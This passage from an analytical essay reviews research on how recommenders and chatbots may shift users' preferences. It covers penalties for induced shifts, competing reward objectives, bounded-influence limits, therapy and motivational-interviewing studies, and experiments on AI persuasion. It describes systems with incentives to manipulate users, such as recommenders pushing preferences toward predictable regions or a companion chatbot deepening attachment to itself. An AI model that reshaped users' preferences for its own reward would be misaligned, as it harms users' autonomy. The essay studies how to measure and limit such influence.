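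The simulation also includes loyalty, which determines how often users come back. Farquhar and colleagues did not treat loyalty as delicate because they assumed it is fine to earn it through good service, and under their method it grew much as before. The developer of a companion chatbot could make the same choice. The chatbot would then have no incentive to change users' preferences about other matters, but it would still have an incentive to strengthen their preference for the chatbot itself. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision", and the mathematics does not determine it.

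The calculation in step 3 is also difficult because it combines the effects of one reply with the preferences that would have followed another, and no real user is ever in that state. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure such an effect without further assumptions, so a designer needs a simulated user.

### Estimating the shift and penalising it

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose training a simulated user on records of real behaviour. They also penalise changes in users' preferences, even when these are side effects that do not benefit the recommender.

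Their user model estimates what a user currently prefers from the lists of items a recommender has offered and the items the user picked. The researchers supply a rule that connects preferences to choices, and they train the model until its estimates predict users' actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they substitute the model for the user. The recommender offers a list, the model picks an item, the pick is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. A developer could therefore estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it.

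Nobody has a formula for a good change of preference, so Carroll and colleagues list a few *safe shifts* and penalise departures from them. One is no shift at all, which they admit is very crude. Another is the "natural" shift, which they define as the way preferences would move if the recommender chose at random. They reward the penalised recommender for engagement as judged separately by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. A recommender that has turned someone into a person who loves whatever it offers will score high by that person's current preferences, but probably not by the other two sets.

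They tested this on simulated users, first giving the recommenders full access to how those users worked. Higher scores are better:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

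Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards one region of the possible range, where their choices were more predictable. The penalty kept preferences much closer to where they started, but reduced engagement by about 30%. The large difference in the sums is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

A real developer would have to rely on the learned user model, which also worked fairly well. Recommenders trained on it scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, measured against the true simulated preferences. When the researchers used the learned model to evaluate them instead, the unpenalised recommender scored 7.17, about twice its true score, but the ranking was still correct.

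Carroll and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, not on real users, because researchers can't observe a real person's true preferences to check an estimate against them. They also built the simulation so that a recommender optimizing for the long term would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they say this won't be true in every real setting.

Conversation adds two problems. First, a recommender's user picks from a list, but Dana answers in her own words, and no simple rule connects what she types to what she wants. Second, random recommendations are a reasonable stand-in for having no recommender, but random replies are a poor stand-in for having no chatbot. Someone whose partner had just humiliated her would probably close the app if it replied at random, and that would not show how she would have felt without a chatbot.

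### Which version of the user should judge?

A developer who removes an incentive or sets a penalty still has to decide whether to go by Dana's preferences as they were, as they are, or as they would have become. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers. In its models, a person's standard for judging the system can change, and the system's actions help determine how.

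Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His original self rates the first exposure at −100, and his new self rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after the second exposure and positive after the third. Original Bob would rather the system had never started, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while new Bob would want it to continue even if he stopped being one, so no policy is best by both standards.

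| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards turning users into people who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
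| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, provided preferences keep to their natural course | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The user now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One standard chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

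Using initial reward can be harmful, even though it seems cautious. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie values at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot were trained to satisfy those values, it would probably keep encouraging the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Natural shifts reward is close to a path-specific objective but has a different problem. For example, Derek most wants to be a poet. Left alone, he would never try, and if he became one he would hate it. A system that judges its actions by the preferences Derek would have had without it will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy, because without the system he would still want to be a poet.

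Derek's case also meets one definition of an incentive to influence but not another. Everitt and colleagues require that the changed preference help the system get its reward. The system gains nothing from Derek's coming to hate poetry, so it has no such incentive. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, the incentive exists if every policy that does best on the objective changes the course of the person's preferences compared with inaction. The system that pushes Derek into poetry meets this definition.

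The two definitions could likewise give different results for a chatbot rewarded for making people feel understood. If Taylor is right that putting an unclear feeling into words tends to change what a person wants, the replies that best make Dana feel understood will also change her preferences. The broader definition counts this as an incentive to influence her, but a developer could still satisfy the narrower one. Under constrained real-time reward, the chatbot might have to stop making her feel understood altogether.

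Carroll and colleagues find that making systems short-sighted, so that they never plan to change anybody, helps prevent influence that takes many steps or that lowers reward too much at first to be worth starting. But a short-sighted system also ignores the long-term harms of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click but loses the user's trust, and only a system that looks further ahead will account for that loss. They argue that the usual training of language models on human ratings resembles final reward and, in some respects, myopic reward, so it has weaknesses of both.

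The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence as long as every version of the user would accept the result over inaction. That sounds right for a teacher or a therapist. In Bob's case, though, it allows the AI only to do nothing, and the same will often be true for people who disagree with their past selves about something important. The researchers doubt that any formula will resolve the problem, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without one.

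### What counts as doing nothing

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues assumes that there is such a thing as doing nothing, though it acknowledges that this can be hard to define in practice. For a chatbot, doing nothing might mean staying silent or giving a dry factual answer. It might also mean not existing, in which case Dana might have called her sister or used a rival company's app.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, leave the baseline for the designer to choose. They think AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever anyone does, so they propose limits on the amount. Let θ(t) be a person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The divergence at time t is

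Δ(t) = d( E[θ(t) under π], E[θ(t) under π₀] ),

where E is the expected value and d is some measure of distance. Their bounded-influence condition has two parts. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap δ.

In an invented example, users of a support chatbot rate how much they want to take their troubles to friends, from 0 to 100. The average starts at 60, and d is the difference between two averages. The two baselines are no chatbot and a weekly call with a trained volunteer. People's wish to confide in friends also falls when they talk to the volunteer, perhaps because a patient stranger is easier to talk to than a busy friend.

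| Week | Chatbot | No chatbot | Volunteer | Δ from no chatbot | Δ from volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 60 | 57 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 54 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 52 | 60 | 51 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 48 | 10 | 2 |
| Sum | | | | 25 | 5 |

If B is 15 and δ is 6, the system breaks both limits when compared with no chatbot, since the sum is 25 and the gap reaches 8 in the third week. It passes easily when compared with the volunteer, even though the users and their preferences are the same in both cases.

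Suppose a second chatbot leaves its users at 60 throughout. Its divergence is zero if the baseline is no chatbot. If the baseline is the volunteer, the gaps are 3, 6, 9 and 12, which add up to 30, so it fails. A chatbot that doesn't change its users can therefore break a limit on influence if the baseline is a helper who would have changed them.

The no-chatbot baseline works especially badly when the preference is for the AI itself. People who have never used a chatbot can hardly want to go back to it, so almost any liking for it would count as influence. A comparison with a plainer chatbot would be more informative, though it would miss any effect the two chatbots share.

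Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the distance from the baseline at one time, so preferences could jump the whole permitted distance in the first week. The formula also compares expected values, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a chatbot moved half its users 20 points towards their friends and the other half 20 points away, a developer who averaged over all of them would find a divergence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence avoids this by comparing whole probability distributions.

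Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch. They report no experiments with it and don't say how large B or δ should be. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some settings and a human tutor for education, and they accept that comparison with no intervention is not enough where people are already on a harmful course, as with addiction. Someone still has to choose the baseline. In the example, a developer who saw the figures first could pass the first chatbot by comparing it with the volunteer and the second by comparing it with no intervention. The condition therefore constrains developers only if they have to name the baseline in advance.

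## Evidence from human listeners in therapy and canvassing

Psychologists were debating whether sympathetic listeners steer people decades before the same question arose about software. They have since studied therapists, counsellors and political canvassers. These studies show how human listeners affect real people, which studies with simulated users can't do.

### Rogers and Skinner

In client-centred therapy, which the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed in the 1940s and 1950s, the therapist gives almost no advice. He tries to see things as the client does, says what he has understood, and accepts the client whatever the client reveals. Rogers called this acceptance "unconditional positive regard" and believed that people who received it would find their own way. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the time, studied how an action's consequences affect whether an animal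 or a person repeats it. A consequence that makes the action more frequent is called a reinforcer. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry pigeon, and attention can be one for a lonely person.

In *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (1956), Rogers and Skinner debated whether a therapist of this kind controls his clients. Skinner argued that people easily recognise control in threats and punishments but overlook it in approval, affection and good teaching, which can change behaviour just as effectively. On this view, a therapist who treats clients kindly is still controlling them.

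Rogers conceded that the therapist creates certain conditions, that the client has little say in them, and that the therapist expects particular results. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, he also described psychology as moving towards "if-then" laws, and thought that few people realised how far it had got. But he denied that the therapist picks the client's goals. He argued that empathy and acceptance make people more self-directing, so the therapist's control at the start leads to choices that are the client's own.

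Skinner doubted that such a therapist had really given up control. A client might decide to become a better liar, or to murder his boss. If the therapist would then step in, he has been in control all along and has merely approved of the client's goals so far. If he would never step in, the client's upbringing, religion and friends would still influence the choice. That last point is right, but it shows only that the baseline already contains other people's influence, not that the therapist adds to it in any particular direction.

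Rogers's defence depends on his having been equally warm whatever his clients said, which researchers can check. If he was even a little warmer after some kinds of statements, his warmth could have rewarded them, and he might have partly shaped the direction his clients found.

### Rogers's own sessions

Charles Truax, who had worked with Rogers, made this check in *Reinforcement and Non-Reinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966). He drew 40 excerpts from across a single long, successful case of Rogers's. Each contained a remark by Rogers, the client's answer and Rogers's next remark. Raters scored Rogers for empathy and warmth, which Truax treated as possible rewards, and for directiveness, which he treated as a mild punishment. They also scored the client on nine kinds of behaviour, including insight, vagueness, anxiety and talking in a style like the therapist's.

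For five of the nine kinds of behaviour, Rogers's acceptance depended on what the client had just said, which it should not have done if it was unconditional. He responded more favourably to insight, for example. Truax found that four of those five kinds changed over the course of the therapy in the direction that Rogers's responses favoured, while only one of the other four changed. Seven of the nine results were therefore what we would expect if Rogers was reinforcing some behaviours.

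That is suggestive, but nine behaviours is a small sample. If Rogers's selective warmth was unrelated to which behaviours changed, and five of the nine were going to change anyway, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in six. The evidence also comes from one therapist and one client, with no comparison case. The client's progress may have drawn out Rogers's warmth rather than the other way round, since clients in successful therapy presumably gain insight whoever is listening, and a clear statement is easier to respond to with empathy than a muddled one.

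According to Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Rogers was unaware of responding selectively and denied that he did. Miller considers it quite possible to do this without knowing. If Truax was right, Rogers rewarded people for going a certain way even though he sincerely meant to leave them free. Accounts of manipulation that require intent would not count this as manipulation.

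In an experiment for a thesis held by Michigan State University, King reinforced certain kinds of statement in interviews resembling therapy, and people's speech changed accordingly. But he rejected all his hypotheses about the change carrying over to other situations. A listener's approval can evidently change what people say during an interview, but showing that it changes what they want afterward takes further evidence.

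### Listening that takes a side

Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. This counselling method does deliberately what Truax thought Rogers did without realising it. Counsellors use it mostly with people who are unsure about changing a habit, such as heavy drinking. Miller and Rollnick (2013), in *Conversations about Change*, note that people readily notice signs of reluctance, willingness and commitment in everyday speech. A counsellor who tells a drinker to stop will usually hear the case for drinking, because the drinker already knows both sides and will supply whichever one the counsellor leaves out. The method aims to have the drinker make the case for stopping.

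Suppose a man tells a counsellor, "I know I ought to cut down, but a drink is the only way I ever relax." The counsellor could reply that part of him thinks it is time to cut down, or that his evenings would be hard to get through without a drink. Both replies are accurate, and either could make him feel understood. A counsellor practising motivational interviewing will tend to choose the first and ask him to say more about it. Dana's chatbot also had to choose what to reflect back, but a counsellor using this method chooses deliberately.

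Miller explains the effect with two older ideas from social psychology. Leon Festinger held that people are uncomfortable when their words and attitudes conflict, and often change their attitudes to match. Daryl Bem held that people learn what they think partly by hearing what they say. On either theory, someone who argues for a position on a matter they care about, without feeling pushed, is likely to move towards it. Miller adds that someone forced at gunpoint to promise to change wouldn't come to mean the promise, so the method works partly because people don't feel pushed.

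*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, which Miller co-wrote, divides the method into two active components. The relational component is empathy and a collaborative spirit, and the technical component is "the differential evocation and reinforcement of client change talk". The method takes its empathy from Rogers and the word "reinforcement" from Skinner.

### What coders find

*Change talk* is anything a client says in favour of changing, and *sustain talk* is anything in favour of carrying on. Coders go through transcripts one statement at a time. In the system described in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language*, they sort both kinds of talk into desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment, and rate the strength of each statement from +5 to −5. "I want to cut back on using marijuana" expresses a desire,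 and "I swear I will never use marijuana" a commitment.

To measure selective listening, coders also record which side each of the counsellor's questions and reflections concerns, and then count what the client says next. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* applied this to 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia, in which change talk meant talk in favour of taking their medication:

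| What the therapist had just said | Sustain talk | Change talk | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about not taking medication | 58% | 8% | 35% |
| Question about both sides | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| Other remarks | 6% | 7% | 87% |

Reflections worked the same way. Those about taking medication usually drew out change talk, and those about not taking it mainly drew out sustain talk. Affirming the patient or stressing that the decision was theirs led to a neutral statement nine times out of ten, which surprised the researchers. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* found much the same among people with substance-use problems. Questions and reflections about change drew out change talk, but the general category of recommended remarks did so 44 times, about the 43 expected by chance.

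Supportive remarks that didn't focus on either side barely affected which side people argued for, while remarks about one side had a large effect. Some of this is how conversation works, because people who are asked about missed tablets talk about missed tablets, and what they want may not have changed.

Whether the talk is associated with later behaviour matters more. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017), in *The long view of meta-analysis*, combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants to test both components of the theory. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises the results. Counsellors who used more of the recommended techniques heard much more change talk, but they also heard more sustain talk, which the theory doesn't predict. Longer sessions contain more of everything, which may explain some of this. When the analysts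 used proportions instead of totals, a higher proportion of recommended techniques was associated with a slightly higher proportion of change talk.

The share of change talk in what clients said for and against change predicted whether they changed their behaviour, but the total amount of change talk didn't. Clients who produced more sustain talk did slightly worse. The analysis found no support for the relational component, and so no sign that empathy mattered in the way the theory says.

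I don't think this proves that selective listening changes what people want. Clients who already want to stop drinking would talk more about stopping, and be more likely to stop, even if the counsellor had no effect on them. The lack of an effect of empathy is also hard to interpret, because counsellors in these studies have usually trained to be empathic. If they are all reasonably empathic, their empathy may vary too little to predict outcomes.

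### Staying neutral

Miller thinks a counsellor should decide consciously whether to steer. If a client is wondering whether to have children, he considers it none of his business to influence the decision. If a client is injecting a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine, he wants to steer, and an addiction clinic would expect him to. An adolescent deciding whether to use condoms falls somewhere in between. He recommends a test from his colleague Terri Moyers, who imagines a waitress whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary and asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to sit there without an opinion. This is a sensible way to judge what the public will tolerate, but it leaves out the client's view.

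Miller says that a counsellor who intends to stay neutral will still favour one side if they listen to it more attentively. He recommends an exercise called decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the pros and cons when asking questions, affirming, reflecting and summing up. He and Rollnick provisionally concluded that this isn't motivational interviewing, because it has no goal for the client to move towards.

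However, giving both sides equal attention can itself influence people. Miller and Gary Rose reviewed the research in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (2015) and concluded that the exercise tends to reduce commitment to change in people who are still ambivalent. This makes sense for someone who leans towards stopping drinking, because an hour divided equally between the two sides gives the case for drinking more attention than he would have given it himself.

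### Listening added to a persuasive story

Motivational interviewing combines listening and direction in the same sentences, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. The two are easier to separate in political canvassing. In earlier field experiments, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation could reduce prejudice for months. Canvassers who use this approach listen without judging and also tell personal stories, so campaigners could reasonably believe that the listening made people receptive to the stories.

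Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change*, tested that belief. They had trained professional canvassers hold video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States. The subject was unauthorised immigration, a prominent topic of disagreement there. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. Independently of that, they randomly decided whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening while participants gave their opinions. This makes four groups:

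1. A story and high-quality listening.
2. A story without high-quality listening.
3. High-quality listening without a story.
4. Neither.

Participants' answers immediately afterwards and five weeks later showed that the story had reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to policy. High-quality listening gave people a better view of the canvasser and made them think harder about what they heard. Theorists had expected listening to help persuasion partly through these two effects, but the story was just as effective without high-quality listening.

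The listening changed how people saw the listener, but that change seems to have had almost no effect on their political preferences. This is good evidence that a person can respond warmly to being listened to without becoming easier to persuade. It is stronger than the evidence from Truax or the coding studies, because the researchers assigned treatments at random and preregistered their plan.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect. With four equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier answers, the margin of error on any extra persuasion due to listening would be about a fifth of a standard deviation either way. Adjusting for earlier answers would narrow it. Two real effects could also have cancelled out. Perhaps people were more open to a canvasser who listened well, but also took the chance to explain at length why they disagreed. If Miller is right that people talk themselves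 into things, letting an opponent of unauthorised immigration set out his reasons strengthens his belief in them just before he hears the story meant to change his mind. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, and it may be wrong.

### Listening with no message

Guy Itzchakov and his colleagues have found that speakers' attitudes can change even when the listener doesn't try to persuade them. Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017), in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*, proposed that an empathic and non-judgmental listener makes speakers less anxious about how they come across, so they have less need to defend their position, notice that they hold conflicting views, and end up with less extreme attitudes. For instance, a man who strongly supports banning cars from the town centre might mention to such a listener that his mother can't walk very far. He might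 then still support the ban, but less strongly.

*I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* reports four laboratory experiments that consistently supported this account. Good listening also weakened the link between holding contradictory views and feeling torn. Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2020), in *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes*, suggest a related mechanism, in which a good listener helps people gain enough insight to take in threatening facts about themselves.

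This is preference shaping when the attitude concerns what someone wants, even though the listener has no result in mind. It is unclear how much of the change good listening causes, because experiments usually compare good listeners with moderate or poor ones. A poor listener may make speakers defensive and their attitudes more extreme, in which case good listening might only leave speakers where they would have been without the conversation.

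The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. In *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, high-quality listening didn't reduce speakers' anxiety as it had in earlier studies, but the participants were discussing their strengths of character, a pleasant subject that most people will listen to anyway. *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides* (2025) reports greater self-insight and some attitude change after listening training for people from different countries who disagreed, but describes its evidence as only "semi-causal".

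Political attitudes seem harder to change. *Harmony in Political Discourse* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 379, 269 and 741 participants, who recalled or imagined a conversation with a supporter of the opposing party who listened either well or less well. Those in the good-listening groups reported being more open, but their attitudes didn't change. The experiments measured feelings about people on the other side, such as how a Democrat feels about Republicans, so the result is weak evidence about views on policy. Imagining a good listener is also probably a weaker experience than talking to one.

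### How the findings fit together

The canvassing experiment and the 2017 experiments seem to conflict because they measured different things. Santoro and colleagues tested whether people moved in the direction of the story, while Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro tested whether people on either side became less extreme. Suppose two supporters rate a policy 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and two opponents rate it 2. After an hour with good listeners, the supporters give it 5 and the opponents give it 3. The average is still 4, so listening hasn't moved the group toward either side, but the average distance from the midpoint has halved from 2 to 1. Researchers can check for this by analysing supporters and opponents separately.

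The canvassing result also does not show that selective listening is harmless. The canvassers listened without judging whatever people said about immigration, and the persuasion came from the story they told. A counsellor practising motivational interviewing tells no story and gets the client to supply the arguments, so the listening does not accompany a separate persuasive message. An experiment on selective listening would randomly assign listeners to reflect one side of what people said, the other side, or both, with every reflection equally accurate. If speakers in all three groups felt equally well understood but wanted different things a month later, the difference would come from which statements the listeners reflected.

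A chatbot that argues for a position is like the canvasser who tells a story, and a warmer tone might add very little to its persuasive effect. A chatbot that reflects a user's hurt more readily than her loyalty is closer to the counsellor, even if it never recommends anything. Dana's chatbot gave no advice, so the canvassing experiment is less reassuring in her case than it might seem.

Human listeners also affect how much people want to talk to them again, which corresponds to a preference for the AI itself. Itzchakov and colleagues (2025) report that, in earlier research, people were more willing to have another conversation with someone who disagreed with them if that person listened well. Their own three experiments asked about willingness to spend time with political opponents in general, and there the effect was small and inconsistent, averaging 0.20 of a standard deviation. Good listening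 may well improve attitudes toward the listener more than attitudes toward the listener's political group. These results come from questionnaires, and people who say they would talk again don't always do so.

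## Single-conversation experiments on opinions, choices and advice

A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations in a day, and researchers can randomly assign its instructions for each one, so experiments on chatbots are often much larger than those on human listeners. Most chatbot experiments concern preferences such as which policy to support, how much to give to charity, or whether to make up after a quarrel.

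An ideal test of whether feeling understood causes the effect would change how understood people feel and keep everything else the same, including the facts, the arguments and the side the chatbot takes. None of the experiments below quite does this. Some change something closely related, such as the chatbot's tone or how much it listens before it argues, and others only ask people afterwards how they felt.

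### Ratings, choices and sums of money

Participants usually rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare them with a group that had a different conversation or none. Ratings can detect small changes, but participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. Ratings also don't distinguish a change in what a person believes from a change in what they want.

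Choices come closer than opinions to what people will actually do, but few participants may make the choice an experiment measures. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a discussion paper from the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2025) let participants copy a ready-made letter to their representative in Congress after a chat about the war in Ukraine. Too few copied it to allow a useful comparison between groups, and Walter could not see whether anyone sent it.

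Dividing money is a useful test of generosity because giving costs the participant something. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter gave each person 100 cents to divide with someone who held the opposite view. People gave away 20 to 25 cents on average, regardless of which attempt at persuasion they had received. His sample was too small to reliably detect differences below about 7 cents. Generosity towards an opponent is also a different preference from a view on immigration, so this result is only weak evidence against the changes he found in people's opinions.

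### A chatbot that validates and one that argues

In the first experiment, in December 2024, 811 Americans rated what the next administration should do about Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter left out people who chose the middle option (keep support at its current level). The others chatted for six minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He instructed one version to argue for the middle option using a list of fact-checked arguments, and the other to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and supply facts that supported those opinions.

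| After the chat | Validating chatbot | Arguing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the middle | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Moved away from the middle | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Gave the same answer | 83.7% | 62.1% |

People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more, trusted the chatbot more, and felt that it had better addressed their individual concerns, a rating that is the study's closest measure of feeling understood. They also changed their opinions much less. The difference remained a month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

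Feeling more understood therefore went with less opinion change, but the instructions easily explain this, since one chatbot was meant to change people's views and the other to preserve them. Whether validation shaped preferences is harder to tell, because everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot about Ukraine. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average answers hardly changed in the validated group, from 1.80 to 1.84. However, a chatbot can shape someone's preferences without changing his rating, if the new reasons it gives him for his view keep him from softening it over the following week.

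The second experiment, in August 2025, compared three ways of moving people towards the middle on immigration. A chatbot talked to 287 people, human persuaders who earned a dollar for success talked to 283, and another 277 people read a list of ten arguments. The chatbot and the human persuaders had the same list. People felt that the chatbot addressed their concerns best, but on the 7-point scale they moved 0.14 of a point after talking to the chatbot, 0.10 after talking to a human and 0.24 after reading the list. The differences between the three were not statistically significant.

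A printed list can't respond to anyone, so this is fairly good evidence that people can change their opinions without feeling attended to. It is weaker evidence that feeling attended to adds nothing, because the chatbot typically got through only four of the ten arguments, and the extra information in the list could have made up for its inability to respond.

### Holding trust constant

Walter also examined which feelings about the conversation predicted a change of opinion. He put them all into one regression, which estimates what each feeling predicts among people who rated the others the same. The table converts his results to show what a 10-point difference on each 0–100 rating predicts.

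| 10 points more on | Extra movement towards the middle, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Learning something new | 0.027 |
| Reinterpreting what they already knew | 0.056 |
| Trust in the source | 0.051 |
| Enjoyment | 0.009 (not significant) |
| Having their concerns addressed | −0.020 (just short of significance) |

Walter concludes that learning and trust drive the change of opinion and that enjoyment doesn't, though he warns that the analysis is only correlational. The last row leaves out any effect of feeling attended to that works through trust, so it doesn't show that feeling attended to is irrelevant or even slightly unhelpful. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of the analyst who controls for the wrong variable.

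Suppose, as an invented figure, that 10 more points of feeling attended to raise trust by 8 points. Walter's estimate for trust is 0.0051 per point, so the total effect would be

8 × 0.0051 − 0.020 ≈ 0.021.

The total effect would then be positive, although the table shows a negative number. Learning and reinterpretation raise the same problem, because people may take in more from a chatbot that has dealt with their worries. Leaving these variables out would bring the estimate closer to the total effect but still wouldn't make it reliable, because some people rate everything highly, and someone who has just changed her mind may decide afterwards that she must have learned a lot.

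The negative number might also reflect participants' stubbornness. In the first experiment, Walter instructed the chatbot to address every concern and to finish only when the participant was convinced, and he largely reused these instructions in the second. A participant with many objections would then have heard many answers and still been hard to persuade. This could also explain a stranger finding from the second experiment, that each additional argument in a chatbot conversation was associated with 0.1 of a point less movement. Walter thinks the chatbot argued too much, which is also possible.

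### Information and rapport

Assigning instructions at random avoids some of these difficulties. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. When they told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, opinions moved 8.3 points out of 100 compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

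Another instruction was based on deep canvassing, in which the canvasser draws out people's views and listens to them before presenting any arguments. It did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Santoro and colleagues found a similar result with human canvassers, whose listening did not make their stories more persuasive. But the conversations with the models were limited to ten exchanges, so a model that used some of them to listen had fewer left for arguing. Across the eight instructions, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 of a point. The deep-canvassing instruction probably led to more listening and less information, and the lack of information could explain the worse result.

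Other experiments have kept the information more equal across groups. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes two by Lisa Argyle and her colleagues, with nearly 3,700 American adults. In each, a model challenged participants' views on immigration or the school curriculum. Some participants read a single general paragraph, and others read one that the model had adapted to their background. A third group debated with the model for six exchanges, and a fourth had a motivational interview, in which the model asked reflective questions instead of arguing. The researchers checked that the core claims were the same in every group.

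Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. Neither the adapted paragraph nor the conversations did better than the general paragraph, and the motivational interview was often the least effective. This counts against the idea that responsive questioning is a powerful way to change opinions. However, counsellors usually see undecided clients, and someone who firmly opposes a policy has few arguments in favour of it for a chatbot to draw out. Dana, who was annoyed with Tom but wanted to stay, would be a more suitable subject.

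These results seem to conflict with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The amount of information may explain part of the difference. Hackenburg's message was 200 words long, while the conversations averaged seven exchanges and could include many more claims. Walter's list, by contrast, contained more of the arguments than his chatbot used, and it did at least as well.

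### When the AI has to write like a person

A later set of experiments asked participants how understood they felt. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, and didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. On political issues, the AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

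The researchers therefore limited some of the AI systems to replies about as long and as fast as the debaters'. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the limited AI did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

| Outcome, from 0 to 100 | Change when the researchers limited the AI |
|---|---|
| Movement of opinion | −4.2 |
| Strength of the partner's arguments | −11.8 |
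| How much people felt they had learned | −11.8 |
| How understood they felt | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

The researchers conclude that the AI persuades through the amount of information it provides, because the ratings of arguments and learning fell most. They are probably right about most of the effect, but felt understanding fell more than half as much, so this experiment can't separate the effects of information and felt understanding. If the loss of felt understanding explained the whole loss of persuasion, each point of felt understanding would shift opinion by about 0.6 of a point (4.2 divided by 6.8). At that rate, a 22-point rise in felt understanding would shift opinion as much as an entire conversation with the unlimited AI, which seems too much. A smaller contribution from felt understanding is quite possible.

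Another analysis makes it less likely that the AI's manner contributed much. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human persuaders were only 0.9 points behind the AI, with a margin of error from 3 points behind to about 1 point ahead. If the AI had also persuaded people by making them feel better understood than humans did, some of its advantage should have remained, though the margin doesn't rule out an advantage of 2 or 3 points. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, but the persuaders chose their own approach and may have suited it to the person.

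The importance of information doesn't mean that people changed their minds because they knew more. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with feeling that one had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with changes of opinion. Walter's measure of learning was also a self-rating, and people can feel they have learned something without having done so, much as they can feel understood by someone who hasn't understood them.

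Most of the change also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

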